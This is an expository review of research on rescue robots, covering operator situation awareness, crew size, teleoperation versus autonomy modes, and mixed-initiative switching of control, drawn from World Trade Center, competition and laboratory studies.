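Casper and Murphy (2003), in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*, drew 17 findings from the World Trade Center data. The findings cover the effects of the surroundings, the skills that people and robots had or needed, the search task, the social side of rescue work, and what information people passed on and when. Both researchers had worked at the site, so they knew the conditions well but were partly assessing their own team. An outsider might have judged some of the difficulties differently.

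In *Human-Robot Interactions in Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue*, Murphy and Casper (2002) combined data from the World Trade Center with data from exercises with Florida rescue workers. Errors of execution, such as mistakes in controlling the robot, were more common than errors of intention, such as sending the robot to the wrong place. They also found that many activities followed standard patterns, and they thought software could carry these out.

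This supports having software do some of the driving while people decide where to search. But many of the driving errors seem to have come from poor sensing, and software with the same narrow camera view wouldn't have detected an obstacle beside the robot either. The laser scanners that researchers normally used for autonomous navigation were too big for a robot the size of a shoebox.

Rubble is also harder to navigate than the open ground on Mars. Spirit's AutoNav looked for a safe path around obstacles, but a robot in a collapsed building often has no way around and has to climb. It faces hazards above and below, and will probably have to descend vertically at some point. For these reasons, Murphy recommended that researchers first help operators see and search. She also wanted semi-autonomous control to make driving easier for exhausted operators.

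Using robots also placed demands on the rescuers. A task force was responsible for the safety of the robot operators it took onto the pile. Operators without field experience would have needed rescuers to look after them, so CRASAR kept them off the pile. Task forces also preferred robots that were easy to use, partly because their own members might have to take over in places too dangerous for civilians. Those members would have had only brief training, so a robot with several levels of autonomy would have needed to show very clearly which level it was in.

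### Five operators in Miami

Burke's team filmed five operators during the Miami drill, and *Moonlight in Miami* is based on five runs and 66 minutes of video. The runs averaged about 13 minutes, roughly twice as long as those at the World Trade Center.

The researchers coded 502 statements and measured how well the coders agreed. Good agreement would mean that different people could apply the categories in the same way, but not that the categories measure awareness, since an operator can describe a picture correctly and still misjudge where the robot is.

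Two or three people ran each robot. The operator drove, a tether manager looked after the cable, and another team member might help interpret the picture. Operators devoted 54% of their statements to building basic awareness, such as working out the robot's state and surroundings. Burke's team concluded that operators spent more time gathering this kind of information than navigating.

Counting statements is an imperfect way to measure time, because an operator who drives in silence for a minute adds nothing to the count. But measurements of robot and operator activity suggest much the same. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter from about 2008 by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, reports that ground robots inside collapsed buildings were moving only 51% of the time, and that only 44% of the operators' activities were directly related to navigation.

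The time operators spend looking around limits how much time automatic driving could save. If software doubled a robot's speed but the operator still needed just as long to look around, a run would take 0.49 + 0.51/2, or about 75%, of its former time. Even if the robot could move instantly, the run would take about half its former time.

Letting the robot drive itself could also make searching harder. When geologists near Haughton Crater handed over all the driving to a person on an all-terrain vehicle, they lost track of where they were. If a rescue robot drove itself through rubble, its operator might have a similar problem, although nobody tested this in Miami.

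### Did talking make the operators more aware?

Burke's team also compared operators whose situation awareness seemed high with those whose seemed low. On a five-point scale, the two operators rated 1 formed the low group, and the two rated 4 or 5 formed the high group. The team left out the fifth operator, who was rated 3.

The operators in the high group talked more to their teammates, especially the tether manager. They said more about search strategy and about where the robot was and which way it was facing, gave more instructions, and reported more of what they saw. The difference in how much the groups talked to the tether manager was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

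That calculation treats every statement as independent, but the statements came from only four people. Someone who likes to think aloud will produce dozens of similar remarks, which are better evidence of that person's habits than of a link between talk and awareness. Comparing people instead of statements gives a much weaker result. Even if both operators in the high group talked more to the tether manager than both operators in the low group, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two people out of four.

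Burke's team had no hypotheses before the study. They compared whom the operators in each group talked to, and the form, content and purpose of what they said. With so many comparisons, some differences are likely to turn up by chance. This approach is reasonable for exploring a new subject, but the results need testing on other operators.

The operators also addressed 40% of their statements to a researcher, which makes it difficult to say how a team would talk without one present. In the coding scheme that Burke and colleagues later published, "researcher" covers someone acting as a scientist or a robot specialist. An operator with a specialist nearby may ask about controls that an ordinary team would have to work out alone. This could have raised the number of remarks about the robot's condition and reduced the number made to teammates.

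It is also unclear whether talking helps operators understand a scene or whether understanding it leads them to talk more. An operator who already understands the scene has more to report and can give better instructions.

In a later study of 28 operators by the same researchers, those with high awareness ratings performed better. Operators who talked more about the goals of the search also found the victim more often, but experience could explain this link because the researchers did not assign some teams to talk and others to keep quiet.

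In a 2004 paper subtitled *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Burke and Murphy described teams of two people and one robot. Operators who talked more about the surroundings, the robot's position and the search strategy seemed to develop a shared mental model with their partners, meaning the same understanding of the place and the task. Burke and colleagues thought that good planning and communication could strengthen this understanding and so improve performance. If so, an operator who can see the picture but has nobody to discuss it with is at a disadvantage.

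### Two people for each robot

Before the attacks, most researchers assumed that one person could operate one robot and that the next step was for one person to drive several. Murphy's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (CRASAR, 2016) says that exercises with a Florida task force had already raised doubts about this. People who had to drive the robot and search at the same time could go past a victim in front of it. Murphy compares adding a second person to having a passenger look for the address while someone else drives through an unfamiliar town.

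She writes that "2 heads are 9 times better than 1" and credits the finding to Burke's doctoral thesis. The handbook chapter also reports a ninefold increase in performance "when two operators work cooperatively". Neither explains what the pairs did better or what they were compared with. Burke's follow-up studies had two people on each robot, so the figure may compare pairs who cooperated well with pairs who did not. If so, it shows the value of cooperation, but not how a pair would compare with one person working alone.

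Two people can either share one robot or drive one each. If there are enough robots and places to search, sharing is better when a pair finds more than twice as many victims as a person working alone. The ninefold figure is far above that threshold, so the real benefit could be much smaller and still justify the second person.

The case for sharing was even stronger at the World Trade Center, because the teams had more robots and operators than places to send them. Letting one person supervise five robots would have freed operators who were already idle, and it might have left fewer people studying each picture. Searchers had missed two of the three sets of remains in one picture even with several people watching.

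After an earthquake, it could make more sense for one person to supervise many robots. Murphy and colleagues note that rescuers may then have thousands of buildings to check, so skilled operators could be scarce, but that most of these buildings are small enough to search on foot or with dogs. The solar arrays that the Carnegie Mellon group had in mind suit this arrangement better because the work is repetitive and the parts carry bar codes, whereas in rubble every void is different and the operator has to recognise unlabelled things.

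According to the handbook chapter, each robot needed two or three people to operate it safely and reliably, depending on its type. Drones and boats usually had one person piloting and another managing the cameras or other equipment. Murphy and colleagues did not consider a crew of two a serious drawback, because rescuers already work in teams of at least two. They were more worried about swarms, which might need too many operators unless the robots became more autonomous and gave people a better understanding of the situation.

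Rescue teams are also harder to train because they have little chance to practise. A bomb squad may go out several times a month, but a rescue team may go out only a few times a year. Splitting the work between two people at least means that neither has to learn all of it at once. Breakdowns add to the work. Ground robots in 2004 ran for an average of only 20 hours between failures, so teams brought two or three complete robots, along with tools and spare parts, and someone had to look after them.

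By 2016, CRASAR had counted 49 disasters in 17 countries where robots had been used since the World Trade Center, and 24 of these involved ground robots. Murphy wrote that responders preferred teleoperation for almost every task, even with drones and boats, because they wanted to watch live and change the plan when something caught their attention. That preference may partly reflect how limited the alternatives were. Kruijff (2012), who worked on a European human-robot rescue team, argued that robots needed more autonomy in perceiving and navigating disaster sites. But he also cited "(Robin) Murphy's Law", named after her by other researchers, which states that robots in real deployments have less autonomy than their designers intended.

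The figure of two or three people per robot is almost two decades old, and recent evidence on crew size is thin. In a 2025 interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology, Murphy said that construction engineers, as well as the operator, need to see the robot's pictures, because freeing a survivor takes an average of ten hours and they have to plan how to do it. She also said that a robot has to be working within about 20 minutes and that operators get little sleep. Neither the interview nor CRASAR's count of deployments includes crew numbers, but nothing Murphy said suggests that one tired person could easily run several robots.

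Some robots have become easier to hand over to rescuers. In January 2016, CRASAR gave a floating lifeguard robot called EMILY to the Greek coast guard, whose crew finished training and took it on patrol the same day. But for searching collapsed buildings, Murphy still recommended small tethered robots that year. A tether solves the power and radio problems, but someone has to hold it because the robot usually has to be lowered from the top of the rubble.

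## Did giving rescue robots more autonomy improve their searches?

The rescue robots at the World Trade Center and in Miami could not drive themselves, so researchers tested autonomy in artificial ruins, mazes and tunnels. A search involves driving the robot, choosing where to look and recognising victims, and whether autonomy helped depends on the task. Beginners did better when the robot steered itself. The best robots of the early 2020s chose where to look nearly as well as expert operators did on a test course. People still did almost all the work of recognising victims.

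### Artificial ruins

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, designed a standard disaster site with three areas. The yellow area resembles a slightly damaged office, with overturned chairs and fallen blinds. The orange area has stairs or a ramp leading to an upper floor with holes in it. The red area simulates a "pancake" collapse, in which floors fall on top of one another, and contains loose blocks, steel bars and platforms that can give way.

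The victims were mannequins. Some had heating pads, motors that moved their fingers, or tape recorders that played calls for help. Sometimes only an arm stuck out of the debris. The organisers moved the walls and the mannequins between rounds so that operators could not learn the layout.

In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004) say they studied competitions held on these courses because few researchers can get to a real disaster and it is hard to collect data at one. At a competition, many teams attempt the same task, the judges know where the victims are, and researchers can film both the robot and the operator's screen.

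But a competition is a poor way to isolate the effect of autonomy. Each team brought its own robot, screen layout and operator, and chose how much to automate. The researchers also couldn't interrupt a run to ask what an operator knew about the robot's surroundings. The operators were usually the people who had built the system, so in *Rescuing Interfaces* Yanco and Drury treat their performance as an upper limit on how well an interface can support its users.

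### Most teams preferred to drive

Yanco and Drury followed the finalists at the AAAI rescue contests from 2002 to 2004, where runs lasted up to 20 minutes. Because the official rules changed from year to year, they calculated a simpler score: the number of victims found, minus a quarter of a point for each minor bump and a whole point for each serious accident, such as bringing down a layer of the pancake collapse.

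Most teams teleoperated their robots nearly all the time, and the rules did not reward them for using more autonomy. But in 2004, one finalist entered fully autonomous robots. The table shows each finalist's averages over six runs that year, though one of Team H's runs has no record of the area covered.

| Team | How the robots drove | Victims found per run | Score per run | Area covered per run |
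|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Mainly teleoperation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 49 m² |
| H | Teleoperation or driving to a set point | 2.3 | 1.7 | 23 m² |
| E | Teleoperation | 2.2 | 1.6 | 32 m² |
| J | Full autonomy | 1.3 | 1.3 | 25 m² |
| G | Teleoperation and autonomy mixed | 0.7 | 0.6 | 16 m² |

Team J's robots had only cameras for sensors. They covered about as much ground as an average competitor's robots and bumped into something only once in six runs, but they found fewer than half as many victims as Team C's. Team G's three robots found fewer victims than Team J's, but the team came second in the contest because the official score also counted other things. Only one team was fully autonomous, and the teams' equipment differed too much for the table to show how much of the gap came from autonomy.

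Team C's history supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. In 2002 its operator gave one robot a destination and directed a second while the first drove there, avoiding obstacles on its own. By 2004 the team was mostly teleoperating one robot and keeping the other as a backup. Its average score rose from 1.8 to 3.0. But the team had also switched from a screen with 14 text windows to a single large display and a joystick, and most of the improvement came from hitting fewer things.

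In 2002, Team D's teleoperated robots found the most victims but were also among the roughest. They averaged 5.3 victims and ten minor penalties per run, and in one run they found seven victims and incurred 17 penalties. The judges also penalised the team for looking at the arena before one of its runs, and this early look may explain some of its success.

In 2002 the organisers tried to encourage autonomy by giving extra points if different robots found different victims, hoping that several robots would search at once. Teams brought several robots but mostly drove them one after another, and the organisers dropped the rule. Yanco and Drury suggested cutting the radio link for part of each run instead, when an autonomous robot could keep searching but a teleoperated one would stop. This would reward robots for coping with a problem that occurs in real searches, since the Solem robot at the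 World Trade Center was lost after its radio failed.

They also give a reason for preferring teleoperation that is unrelated to the rules. In a run of 20 minutes or less, an operator who does all the driving can remember the layout without a map, while one who has let the robot drive may have to work out where the robot is.

### Stuck on something out of sight

Operators did not always understand a robot's surroundings, even when they drove it themselves. Scholtz and colleagues examined 12 runs by the top three teams at RoboCup 2003, a competition in Padua, Italy. All three teams teleoperated their robots. The researchers counted 52 critical incidents, in which a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the building, although their breakdown adds up to 53.

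In 26 of the incidents, an obstacle blocked or trapped the robot. Another 15 involved trouble manoeuvring, such as slipping or bumping, and in 12 the robot was tilted, overturned or damaged. Operators often didn't know what had caught the robot, and they might realise it was stuck only because the picture had stopped changing or they could hear the motors racing.

One operator wore video goggles and could turn a camera by moving his head. He got the robot through some very tight spaces by looking down at its front wheels to line them up with gaps. His team had six encounters with obstacles, compared with nine and 11 for the other two teams.

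Scholtz and colleagues traced every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot's position, condition or surroundings. This was partly because most of the other causes in their scheme could not apply with one operator and no autonomy. The incidents still show which jobs software might take over. Sensors around the robot could prevent a bump that the operator can't see coming, but freeing a robot from wire mesh is much harder to automate.

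### What the Idaho robot controlled

A group at the Idaho National Laboratory had been working with robots in hazardous places for the US Department of Energy. Mobile robots there were either teleoperated or fully autonomous, and the group wanted something in between. It developed a robot that could take over some or all of the driving, with four modes that the operator could switch between. The descriptions in the table come from *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue* (Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble) and *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005).

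| Mode | What the operator controls | What the robot controls |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | All movement | Nothing, except that it stops if it detects that communication has failed |
| Safe | Direction and speed | Slows down near obstacles, stops before hitting them and refuses commands it cannot carry out safely |
| Shared | The general direction, when the operator wants a change or the robot asks | The path and the steering, using what it can sense within about 6 to 10 metres |
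| Autonomous | The task, such as "search this area" | The route and all the driving |

Safe mode works like the safeguarded teleoperation that Carnegie Mellon tried for lunar rovers. The robot calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop about five centimetres short of an obstacle, and slows down in many small steps. It always stops at the same distance from the obstacle, however hard the operator pushes the joystick, so its behaviour is easier to predict. If the operator drives past an obstacle instead of towards it, the robot may slow down but won't stop.

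A robot in safe mode won't touch a closed door, so the operator has to switch to teleoperation to push the door open. Autonomous mode is useful when the radio link is unreliable or the operator is busy.

The Idaho laboratory entered the robot in the 2002 AAAI contest and reported that the most successful runs were mainly in shared mode. But the mapping software did not yet work with the rest of the system, so the operator had trouble remembering where the robot was. Yanco and Drury do not name the teams they describe, but Team B's robot, touch screen and four modes match the laboratory's. In its best 2002 run, Team B found three victims with five minor penalties. In another run it also found three, but had six serious accidents.

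Team B won the next year, with an average of 3.4 victims per run. It had the same four modes, but now also had a working map, and the video had moved from a separate monitor to the main screen. In 2002 the operator had driven for several minutes with the camera pointing to one side, because nothing on the screen showed which way the camera was facing. The map and the display probably helped at least as much as the modes, though five runs in a different arena are limited evidence.

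### Beginners did better when the robot steered

The Idaho group then tested the two middle modes on people who had never used the robot. In its first experiment, 107 visitors to the laboratory's science fair had one minute to find five objects: two mannequins, a stuffed dog, a broken robot and a fake bomb. The visitors were aged 3 to 78, with an average age of 14. They couldn't see the robot from where they sat and had no chance to practise driving it.

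People in shared mode, where the robot did the steering, found an average of 2.87 objects, 22% more than the 2.35 found by people in safe mode. The difference was statistically significant. *I call shotgun!*, which seems to report the same experiment, found that people did best when they concentrated on searching and gave the robot only occasional directions.

The test was hard for drivers because they had only one minute and no practice. Many people in safe mode must have spent part of that minute learning how the joystick worked, which the others hardly needed to know. The result is good evidence that the robot could drive better than a complete beginner, but it doesn't show how long that advantage would last once people had learned to drive.

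In the third experiment, operators had more time and much more help. The group divided 120 volunteers, mostly high-school students, into 20 teams of six. Two people on each team worked the camera, two drove and two navigated, and none could see the other stations' screens. Each team had to guide the robot through a maze at the St. Louis Science Center and get three mannequins in view.

| Mode | Average time to finish | Driving errors |
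|---|---|---|
| Safe | 641 seconds | 25.1 |
| Shared | 467 seconds | 16.8 |

An error meant that someone pushed the joystick in a direction the robot had blocked, which made the joystick vibrate. Teams in shared mode finished 27% sooner than teams in safe mode and made a third fewer errors. Most of the reduction in errors came from finishing sooner, because the error rates were similar, at about 2.3 a minute in safe mode and 2.2 in shared mode.

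Bruemmer and colleagues used joystick movements to measure workload and found that teams in safe mode moved the joystick more. This measure is doubtful for comparing the two modes, because a driver moves the joystick less when the robot steers itself but may be thinking just as hard about what the robot is doing. None of the three experiments used the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

The navigators in the third experiment also had a paper map showing where the mannequins were, so the teams only had to reach known places in a maze and did not have to search. The first experiment did involve searching, but only of a small area for one minute. The two experiments are therefore much stronger evidence about driving than about deciding where to look.

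The studies also compared fixed levels of autonomy. Each participant used one mode throughout, although in normal use an operator could switch. So the results can't show whether people would have chosen the right mode for each part of the course, or how much switching would have hurt their performance.

The group's second experiment suggests that a better picture of the surroundings can help a driver without a change of mode. In it, 64 visitors to the Science Center had three minutes each to explore the maze in safe mode. Half used live video and half used a three-dimensional map that the robot built as it moved. Both groups explored about the same share of the maze, but map users made an average of 11.0 errors, compared with 14.3 for video users. They also moved the joystick 14% less. Joystick movement is a fairer measure of effort here because everyone used the same mode.

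The map needed only 64,000 bits a second, while the video needed three million. This difference could matter a great deal in a building full of concrete and steel, where a strong radio signal is hard to maintain. But the visitors were exploring a maze and had no victims to identify. The map was built from a flat plan of the walls, so an arm in a pile of debris would be hard to recognise on it.

### Fighting for control

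In an earlier trial, the robot automatically started a routine to free itself when it got stuck. Some people in shared mode found this confusing, and videotapes showed that they sometimes tried to drive the robot while the routine was running. Bruemmer and colleagues call this a fight for control, and they changed the software to prompt for permission before starting the routine.

A robot can also confuse its operator by not moving when told to. Suppose an operator is driving a robot through a doorway in safe mode. The camera faces forward, so the door frame leaves the picture well before the robot reaches it. The operator sees the next room and thinks the robot is through. When the robot detects the frame beside its wheels and stops, the operator sees no reason for it.

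Operators can experience mode confusion, which means they misunderstand what the robot's current mode allows it to do. If they forget that the robot is in safe mode, they may think it has broken down when they only need to steer a little to one side. The Idaho screen marked each blocked direction with a red oval, and the designers added a vibrating joystick because people could overlook the ovals.

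Some students in the third experiment came to trust the robot more than each other. When teammates told them to turn, drivers sometimes refused and said it was better to let the robot choose the path. Other drivers ignored both the robot's choices and their teammates. Bruemmer and colleagues collected these stories from observations and conversations, and did not count how often either happened or assess who was right.

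All the participants in the three experiments were beginners, so the results can't show whether experts would gain as much. According to Bruemmer and colleagues, Yanco and Drury had already given the same technology to disaster specialists from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. *Where am I?* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) reports results that are less encouraging for autonomy. Operators spent an average of 30% of their time solely on working out the robot's situation, and they found it harder to keep track of its situation in autonomous mode. They knew less about the space behind the robot than about the space in front or at the sides, and they did not use the maps it made.

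The beginners gained speed from letting the robot steer, while the specialists had trouble keeping track of it. Both findings can be true, since the Idaho experiments did not test how much people knew about the robot's surroundings. But speed alone is not enough to judge a mode. A rescuer has to tell others where a victim is and may have to send the robot back, which is difficult without knowing where it has been.

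In *Autonomy mode suggestions for improving human-robot interaction*, Baker and Yanco (2004) reported that operators in their studies rarely changed autonomy modes, even when a change would have improved their performance. They proposed a method for a rescue robot to suggest mode changes.

Operators may stay in one mode because changing it takes their attention away from the picture, or because they do not know that another mode would work better. The robot could help with the second problem by suggesting a mode, but it might misjudge what the operator is trying to do. For example, if a chair blocks the way in safe mode, the robot might suggest shared mode so that it can look for a way round, when the operator wants to push the chair aside and needs teleoperation.

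### Sending the robots in without directions

By the early 2020s, robots could do much more of the searching themselves. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested a system that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its partners had built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. In this competition, run by a US military research agency, teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground buildings for objects. CSIRO's team tied for the highest score in the September 2021 final and came second on a tie-break.

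The robots shared maps and divided the exploring among themselves. The operator could let them explore on their own, drive one by remote control, or use what the team called directed autonomy. In this mode the robots still planned and drove for themselves, but the operator could assign a task or mark an area as a priority.

Only 12 of the study's 16 missions compare the two ways of working. The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, which Robinson and colleagues analysed afterwards. The operator had teleoperated the robots for only 3.6% of the time, mostly to send them to new areas, and this led to two extra finds. Because the operator intervened so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots could manage alone.

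The 12 controlled missions took place at a test site in Brisbane, on three courses with tunnels, ramps, rocks and dead ends. Three or four robots, some on tracks and some on legs, had 30 minutes to find 16 objects. Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours' experience of the system, searched every course twice. They could direct the robots however they liked the first time, but had to let them explore alone the second time. In both cases the operator checked the robots' finds before submitting them.

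| Course | Operator | Objects found with directions | Objects found without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| **Total out of 96** | | **90** | **79** |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81. The difference appears to be two objects the operator classified after time ran out.

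Most of the operators' advantage came from a single pair of missions on the second course. An obstacle there left only a narrow gap, and the robots working alone got stuck in one area and covered little new ground. With an operator directing them, they got past the obstacle. Without that pair, the totals would be 76 out of 80 with an operator and 72 without one. Three of the six pairs were tied. Operators therefore helped a great deal the one time the robots got stuck, but added little when the robots were exploring normally.

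The directed robots also did better on the other measures, by similar amounts. They covered 17,714 square metres in total, 11% more than the undirected robots, and travelled 14% further. They had two safety incidents, such as falling into a ditch, while the undirected robots had three, but that difference is too small to mean anything. People followed every robot on foot, ready to stop it before it damaged itself, which rescuers could not do inside a collapsed building.

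Operators used directed autonomy for 70% of the time and left the robots fully autonomous for 12%. Robinson and colleagues report that operators drove the robots directly for 7.6% of mission time in one place and 1.25% in another, but either figure is far less than in the contests of 2002 to 2004. Operators stepped in mainly to send robots to promising areas or guide them through difficult spots.

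The operators reported significantly higher mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could direct the robots, though they did not rate their own performance higher. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators took control because they lacked confidence in the robots, then rolled them over and damaged them.

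One weakness of the comparison is its small and unusual sample of two people who knew the system very well. The directed mission also always came first, so the operator had already seen the course and its objects before the second mission. This could not help the robots explore, but it could help the operator check their finds more quickly. Although the site was rough, it had room for robots far bigger than the shoebox-sized ones used at the World Trade Center, and the team had placed radio relays around it in advance.

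### Who recognised the victims?

Even when the robots received no directions, the missions depended on a person to recognise objects. The robots' software picked out possible finds, but it had to be sensitive enough to work in unfamiliar places, so it raised many false alarms. An operator looked at each picture and its position on the map and decided whether to submit it. "Full autonomy" in this study therefore means that the robots did all the driving and exploring.

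People had also identified the victims in the earlier contests. Yanco and Drury found that operators relied on video to spot a victim and used heat or sound only to confirm it. Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, explain that robots commonly needed people even when nothing had gone wrong, because their sensors and pattern recognition were limited. Team J in 2004 seems to be the exception. Yanco and Drury say its result would have been the same without any interface, which suggests that its software also identified the victims.

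Objects were also fairly easy to recognize on the Brisbane courses. The robots were looking for a short list of known objects, mostly ropes, helmets and backpacks. Only one of the 16 objects was a mannequin representing a survivor, and the robots detected it within six minutes in all 12 missions. A robot that can find a mannequin in a tunnel might still miss a person covered in grey dust, as people watching the video at the World Trade Center missed some of the remains.

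Directing the robots can also delay when a person looks at what they have found. According to the mission logs, the robots detected the mannequin after an average of 3 minutes 12 seconds with directions and 4 minutes 6 seconds without. But the operators looked at the picture later when they directed the robots, at 6 minutes 13 seconds into the mission rather than 5 minutes 56 seconds.

In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't review the picture until more than ten minutes later. Nobody had told the operators to check finds as quickly as possible. Also, in the missions without directions, they had seen the course before. Still, a real rescue team would want someone whose only job was to look at the pictures, or software that put possible survivors at the top of the list.

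## Who should decide when control changes hands, the operator or the robot?

Baker and Yanco found that operators tended to leave a robot in the wrong mode. One remedy is to let the robot switch modes itself.

The main argument for letting the operator decide is that the operator knows what the robot is there to do. Software mostly has to guess why someone has slowed down or left the planned route. An operator can also act before the robot goes wrong, for instance by taking the controls when the sensor readings start to look unreliable.

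The argument for letting the robot decide is that an operator distracted by a radio call or a second task drives worse and is also less likely to notice it. Software can check the robot's progress continuously. It can also act when the operator can't, for example after a loss of radio contact like the Solem robot's at the World Trade Center.

A busy operator may forget to hand over control, and a robot's software may take control while the operator is halfway through a manoeuvre. A group at the University of Birmingham tested both switching by the operator and switching by the robot in laboratory experiments.

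### Letting the operator switch

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework for controlling a remotely operating mobile robot*, began with human-initiative control. Twenty-four people drove a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back, and 23 provided usable data. Each person tried three types of control, in an order that varied between people: teleoperation; autonomy, in which they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there; and human-initiative control, in which they could press a button to switch between the first two.

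The experimenters impaired each control mode in a different part of the maze. In one part, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the robot worse at working out its position and avoiding obstacles. In another, they handed the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. Operators were told to prioritize the cards over driving.

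| Way of working | Average time | Collisions per run | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-initiative | 413.6 seconds | 0.57 | 41.4 |
| Teleoperation | 429.6 seconds | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy | 483.9 seconds | 0.61 | 35.2 |

When people could switch modes, they finished 15% sooner than in the autonomy mode. They finished only 4% sooner than in teleoperation, but had fewer than a quarter as many collisions. Recordings showed that most of the teleoperation collisions happened while people were trying to steer and answer the cards at once.

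Switching made no measurable difference to performance on the cards. A set took 39 to 42 seconds in every mode, compared with 33 seconds for people working without a robot. Deciding when to switch also seems to take effort. Participants called human-initiative control "more stressful and demanding" than the autonomy mode, but also "more fun", and many preferred it.

The experiment's design favoured switching, because a robot kept in one mode throughout had to cross a stretch where the experimenters had impaired that mode. Participants had also experienced both impairments in training. The results are good evidence that trained people can choose the right mode when the reason to switch is obvious, but weaker evidence of how they would handle subtler problems.

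Operators also switched for reasons that had little to do with performance. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control System* (Chiou, 2017) describes one operator who switched 37 times in one run, briefly taking over wherever he thought the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners. Across the group, operators who switched more often did no better.

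### How the software decides to switch

For their 2019 study, Chiou and colleagues built a mixed-initiative controller that could start a switch as well. It relies on an "expert", which in this case is a route planner rather than a person. The controller works as follows:

1. The operator picks a destination on a map of the building.
2. The planner finds the shortest path and calculates how fast the robot should be moving along it. It uses only the map, without any unexpected obstacles or sensor noise, so its answer is optimistic.
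3. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed from the planner's. The difference is the error.
4. It keeps a running average of the error, so that a brief pause counts for little.
5. If the average is large and the robot is not reversing, the software switches to the other mode, whoever was in control. It sounds an alarm, speaks the name of the new mode and shows a notice on the screen.

The running average is

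E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t − 1)

where e(t) is the latest error and E(t) is the average. Suppose that the robot stops dead when it should be moving. The error is then at its maximum of 0.1 metres a second, because the planner cannot ask the robot to speed up by more than that at once. If the average starts at zero, it passes 0.07 after 20 readings.

The first version used a switching threshold of 0.07. The group derived this threshold and the weight of 0.06 by replaying the 2016 runs through the software and looking for the values that best reproduced the operators' own switches, with a penalty for any switch that no operator had made. In a pilot test, however, this version switched far too often.

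The second version used fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large". It also added the rule about reversing, because an operator who is reversing is probably trying to free the robot. Under the group's definitions, an error becomes more "large" than "medium" at about 0.074 metres a second. Since that is barely above the old threshold, the reversing rule may account for much of the improvement.

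The assembly software at Carnegie Mellon estimated whether the person or the robot would finish sooner. The Birmingham controller detects only that progress is poor, then assumes that the other party can do better and that the operator is willing to swap.

### A second visit to the maze

Sixteen participants from the 2016 study came back about seven months later and drove the same maze twice more, once with mixed-initiative control and once with system-initiative control. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with their earlier ones.

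| Who could switch | Average time | Time per set of cards | Workload | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only (2016) | 418.5 seconds | 40.0 seconds | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Either | 374.2 seconds | 34.5 seconds | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Software only | 392.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds | 28.9 | 3.1 |

Practice may explain why participants were 11% faster with mixed-initiative control than with human-initiative control, since they had all used human-initiative control first and already knew the maze. The software started an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and none for four of the 16 participants. So few switches are unlikely to have saved 44 seconds.

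Part of the software's benefit may have come from people knowing it was there. They answered the cards as quickly as they had without a robot to drive, perhaps because they felt able to ignore the robot. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". Practice with the cards could also explain their speed.

The system-initiative runs are more informative. The software made all the switches, about three per run, and people finished sooner than when they had switched ten times themselves. Practice probably helped here too, but a few switches were enough for this maze, and the software could choose them acceptably.

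### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues then tried mixed-initiative control on a real robot in a rescue scenario. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched part of a university building from a remote screen. In each search area they had to find a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, which was a meerkat for a living victim or a teddy bear for a dead one. On leaving each area, they marked their finds and the robot's path on a floor plan.

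Some of the difficulties came from the building, where shiny surfaces interfered with the laser and the wireless signal was weak in one office. The experimenters created others by narrowing a doorway and adding a box that was not on the robot's map.

| Way of working | Average time | Workload | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 366.3 seconds | 38.9 | None |
| Human-initiative | 327.9 seconds | 25.9 | 9.1 |
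| Mixed-initiative | 349.5 seconds | 29.9 | 15.1, including 3.4 by the software |

Human-initiative control was 10% faster than teleoperation, a statistically significant difference. The average time for mixed-initiative control fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to conflict for control, in which the person and the software keep overriding each other. For example, some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it. The software's destination was still the centre of the room, so it treated the detour as poor progress and switched to autonomy. The operators had not finished, so they switched back. The same conflict occurred when operators struggled to get past the box. After each change, the software had to wait a couple of seconds before it could switch again, but this was too short to prevent the conflict.

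The Idaho designers had dealt with a similar conflict over control by making their robot ask permission first. Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the operator and the software negotiate, so that the operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre and the software could insist in an emergency.

Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or slower drivers may have triggered more switches. Participants generally trusted the software, but some found it intrusive. Others thought it unnecessary because they could easily press the button themselves.

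### Giving the software more to go on

The obvious way to reduce these conflicts is to give the software more information about what the operator is doing. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added two sources of information. One was the angle of the operator's head, tracked by a webcam, as a sign of whether the operator was watching the screen. The other was an estimate of where the operator wanted the robot to go, based on the robot's direction and its distance from each possible destination.

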